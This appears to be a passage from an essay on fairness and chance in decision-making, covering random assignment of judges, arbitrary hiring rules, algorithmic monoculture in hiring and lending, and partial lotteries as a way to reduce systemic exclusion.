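None of these experiments included a lottery, so they don't show whether people would forgive random differences between analysts more readily than random differences between scores. They do suggest that part of the support for human experts in surveys such as the one by Meyer and colleagues comes from the label. This isn't necessarily irrational, since people can care about who decides as well as the result. But if a lender keeps inconsistent reviewers because customers trust them, the reviewers' decisions may not justify that trust.

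### Lotteries that pick the judge

Courts have long accepted chance in some places and forbidden it in others. Samaha found almost no case in which an American court struck down an official decision because it was deliberately random. Someone challenged the 1969 draft lottery for the Vietnam War on the grounds that it had not been random enough, and the judge took the complaint seriously. Courts object to randomness mainly in their own rulings. But since judges differ in ability and politics, assigning them to cases by lottery means that chance will in effect decide some cases.

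Samaha accepts this but still defends the arrangement. Excellent judges are scarce and litigants can't share them, so a draw distributes them fairly, much as Broome would use a lottery to allocate a kidney. Elected politicians chose the mix of judges, and random assignment passes that mix on to litigants without letting a court official adjust it. Random assignment also allows researchers to measure how judges differ. The ban on coin tosses has a separate justification, which is that it gives fallible judges a simple rule and protects public confidence in them.

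Of the three arguments, only the one about excellence addresses the situation of the person who drew the wrong judge, but it doesn't fit every case. Many defendants would rather have a lenient judge than an excellent one, and nobody has a claim to leniency. Waldron quotes a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that a defendant has no entitlement to "the luck of a lawless decisionmaker".

Others think random assignment is unfair. Hasday (2000) argues in *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice* that too much in the federal appeals courts depends on which three judges hear a case, and would let the parties' rankings of the judges help determine the panel. Mautner, in *Luck in the Courts*, would keep random assignment but reduce its effect by having each judge decide as most judges in the system would.

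Waldron gives three reasons why luck in one's judge is troubling. People can't plan if they don't know which rule a court will apply to them. They may go to prison or lose money without a good reason. And courts may hold similar people to different standards. But he doesn't think any legal system can eliminate the problem. Two people who do the same thing in different states may face different laws, and the law in any place depends on what its legislature happened to pass. Asking judges to decide on moral grounds instead would not help, because judges disagree about morality too.

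A published lottery is better than an unknown judge for planning, because everyone can know the odds. It does no better at providing good reasons or fair comparison, and Waldron warns that predictability without these is the wrong kind.

A stronger answer to the charge of inconsistency than these defences is that some variation between human decision-makers is unavoidable. Someone has to hear each case, and as long as judges differ, any way of assigning them will give some defendants a harsher judge than others. A court that uses a lottery chooses the least corruptible way to distribute a difference it can't avoid, whereas a bank that adds noise to a score creates a difference it could have avoided. Institutions can therefore accept varied reviewers and reject random scores without contradicting themselves, but only if they also try to reduce the variation. An employer that has never compared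 its interviewers, for example, can't convincingly reject random scores on grounds of equal treatment.

### One arbitrary rule, used everywhere

Creel and Hellman question an assumption that both sides of this argument often share, that an arbitrary decision wrongs the person who loses by it. An employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces is using an arbitrary rule, because the rule doesn't serve the employer's own aims. But a rejected applicant who complains about this is in effect claiming that the employer has a duty to her to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think such a duty exists.

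An employer wrongs a candidate if it rejects her because of her race, or if it advertised other criteria and she relied on them. The wrong is then the discrimination or the broken promise. Creel and Hellman say much the same about treating like cases alike. If a hiring tool picks one of two equally good candidates and rejects the other, it is a worse tool than it could be, and that is mainly the employer's problem. Their argument covers private employers and lenders who are free to set their own criteria, not courts.

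Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many firms use the same rule. Suppose a hiring model has learned to reject graduates of one college because the few in its training data happened to be bad employees. A graduate loses one chance of a job if a single firm uses the model, but she may have to change careers if most firms in her field use it. Creel and Hellman argue that an exclusion this large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even a rule that serves employers well may not be enough to justify it. Firms can also cause this harm with different products if their models learned from the same data.

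The arithmetic is simple. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer shortlists 300 of them.

| How the ten employers decide | Applicants whom all ten reject | Average number of shortlists for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, and every applicant has a 30% chance with each | 28 | 3.1 |
| Separately, but half the applicants have a 50% chance and half have 10% | 175 | 3.6 |
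| With the same model | 700 | 10 |

The middle row is probably closest to human reviewers. They decide separately but partly agree, because some applicants are better qualified or because the reviewers share a prejudice. Nearly all of the 175 people come from the half with poorer chances. Human variation therefore protects people much more from one reviewer's unusual opinion than from an opinion that many reviewers share. It also helps only people who can try elsewhere. A convicted defendant has one judge, so he doesn't benefit if a different judge would have been more lenient.

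### Evidence from four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the first field evidence on shared hiring models. It uses the records of pymetrics, a company that asks applicants to play online games and uses the way they play to predict whether they would suit a job. Between 2018 and 2022, pymetrics assessed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. It usually built a separate model for each employer, but most of the games were the same, and it reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

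The models advised against 42% of applications to an average position. If the verdicts were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected for all of them, as would about 0.02% of people who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but when Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate, they also found clearly more people rejected everywhere than independence would predict.

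For contrast, they analysed an experiment in which the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The proportion of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. But the comparison probably exaggerates how independent ordinary hiring is, because the researchers designed the invented CVs to be about equally attractive. With real CVs, employers would reject some of the same weak candidates even without sharing any software.

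Exclusion by the pymetrics models was also far from total. Because the models always give the same answer to the same data, Bommasani and colleagues could have the company run 939 applicants through 495 of them. At least 52 models favoured each applicant. But people don't apply for every kind of job, so the researchers also limited each applicant to models linked to the ones they had actually faced. It then took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

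### What changes if the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that getting past a screening tool is worth little unless it leads to a job. Suppose each of the ten employers in the example has 20 vacancies. Together they will hire 200 people and turn away 800, whether or not they use the same model. If they all rank applicants identically, the first employer hires the top 20, the next hires the 20 after that, and so on, so an applicant rejected by one employer can still be hired by another.

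Sharing a model does not necessarily change one person's odds either. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, and the rankings are as good as random. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate gets no job only when she comes last, which happens in 2 of the 6 possible rankings, or one in three. If each firm has its own ranking, she gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one in three.

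This is a strong reply for hiring, where the number of jobs doesn't depend much on the software, but it is weaker for lending. If ten banks use the same model and all refuse an applicant who scores 640, her loan doesn't go to somebody else. With ten different models, one of the banks might have lent to her, and the other borrowers would have lost nothing. Hedden and Raghavan grant that more people succeed under varied models if each firm accepts everyone above a fixed threshold. They object that in hiring this amounts to assuming extra jobs, but banks do use fixed thresholds.

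They also doubt that giving more people a chance makes a system fairer. Suppose fairness required giving one candidate a 90% chance of a job and another 10%. Hiring the first would come closer to those odds than tossing a coin. This objection applies more to accidental variation, whose odds nobody has set, than to a weighted lottery, which could use exactly 90% and 10%.

### Designed chance or varied people

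Institutions that use similar scores can reduce the number of people they all reject if each runs its own lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* includes a simulation of this, in which each decision-maker could accept a quarter of the candidates and had a slightly inaccurate estimate of the strength of each person's claim. Jain, Creel and Wilson compared fixed rankings with their version of the partial lottery, measuring systemic exclusion as the share of candidates whom every decision-maker rejected.

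With more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery cut systemic exclusion by more than 20% and lowered expected utility, the average chance that a selected candidate succeeds, by about 2%. The effect grows with repetition if the decision-makers draw separately, since a person with a 50% chance in each draw has only a 12.5% chance of losing three in a row. If ten lenders used the same hash function, an applicant who lost one draw would lose all ten.

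Jain, Creel and Wilson don't regard the existing variation among human reviewers as a satisfactory substitute for a designed lottery. A weighted lottery gives better odds to people with stronger claims, but nothing ensures that human inconsistency does the same. Social bias often concentrates the bad results on marginalised groups. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kline's team found that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of the jobs in its experiment. An institution can also fit a lottery to the problem, for example by drawing lots only where retrained models disagree, but it has no such control over how its reviewers differ.

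The opposing argument is that a lottery near the cut-off only reshuffles people whom the score already rates as borderline. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, imagine a society where the only route to a good life is a test of fighting skill. Drawing lots near the pass mark would not help a gifted musician who failed badly, but a second gatekeeper who valued music would. The researchers call such tests bottlenecks, a term from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, and think society should worry most about those that control many opportunities and allow few exceptions. Having many decision-makers helps only if different people succeed as a result. Jain and colleagues recommend adding randomness where there is only one decision-maker or where different models keep reaching the same answers.

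Varied reviewers can also contribute information. Hedden and Raghavan describe a mathematical model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which every firm scores candidates with its own independent errors. As the number of firms grows, the market comes closer to hiring only the best candidates, because a strong candidate whom one firm underrates is likely to get a high score from another. A random draw can't do this, since its result is unrelated to ability. Hedden and Raghavan consider this a better argument for variety than the one about exclusion. They add that a single model combining all the firms' judgements could do at least as well, though building one may not be practical.

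Whether reviewers are better than a draw depends on why their decisions differ. Suppose half of the applicants who score 640 would repay and half would default. Reviewers who read the whole file approve 60% of the good payers and 40% of the bad ones, while a lottery approves 50% of each. Of every 100 loans, the reviewers make 60 to people who will repay and the lottery makes 50. Now suppose the reviewers approve 60% of white applicants and 40% of black applicants who are equally likely to repay. They do no better than the lottery at picking good payers, and they approve black applicants a third less often than white ones. A lender could find out which case describes its staff by running a noise audit and tracking whether its loans are repaid.
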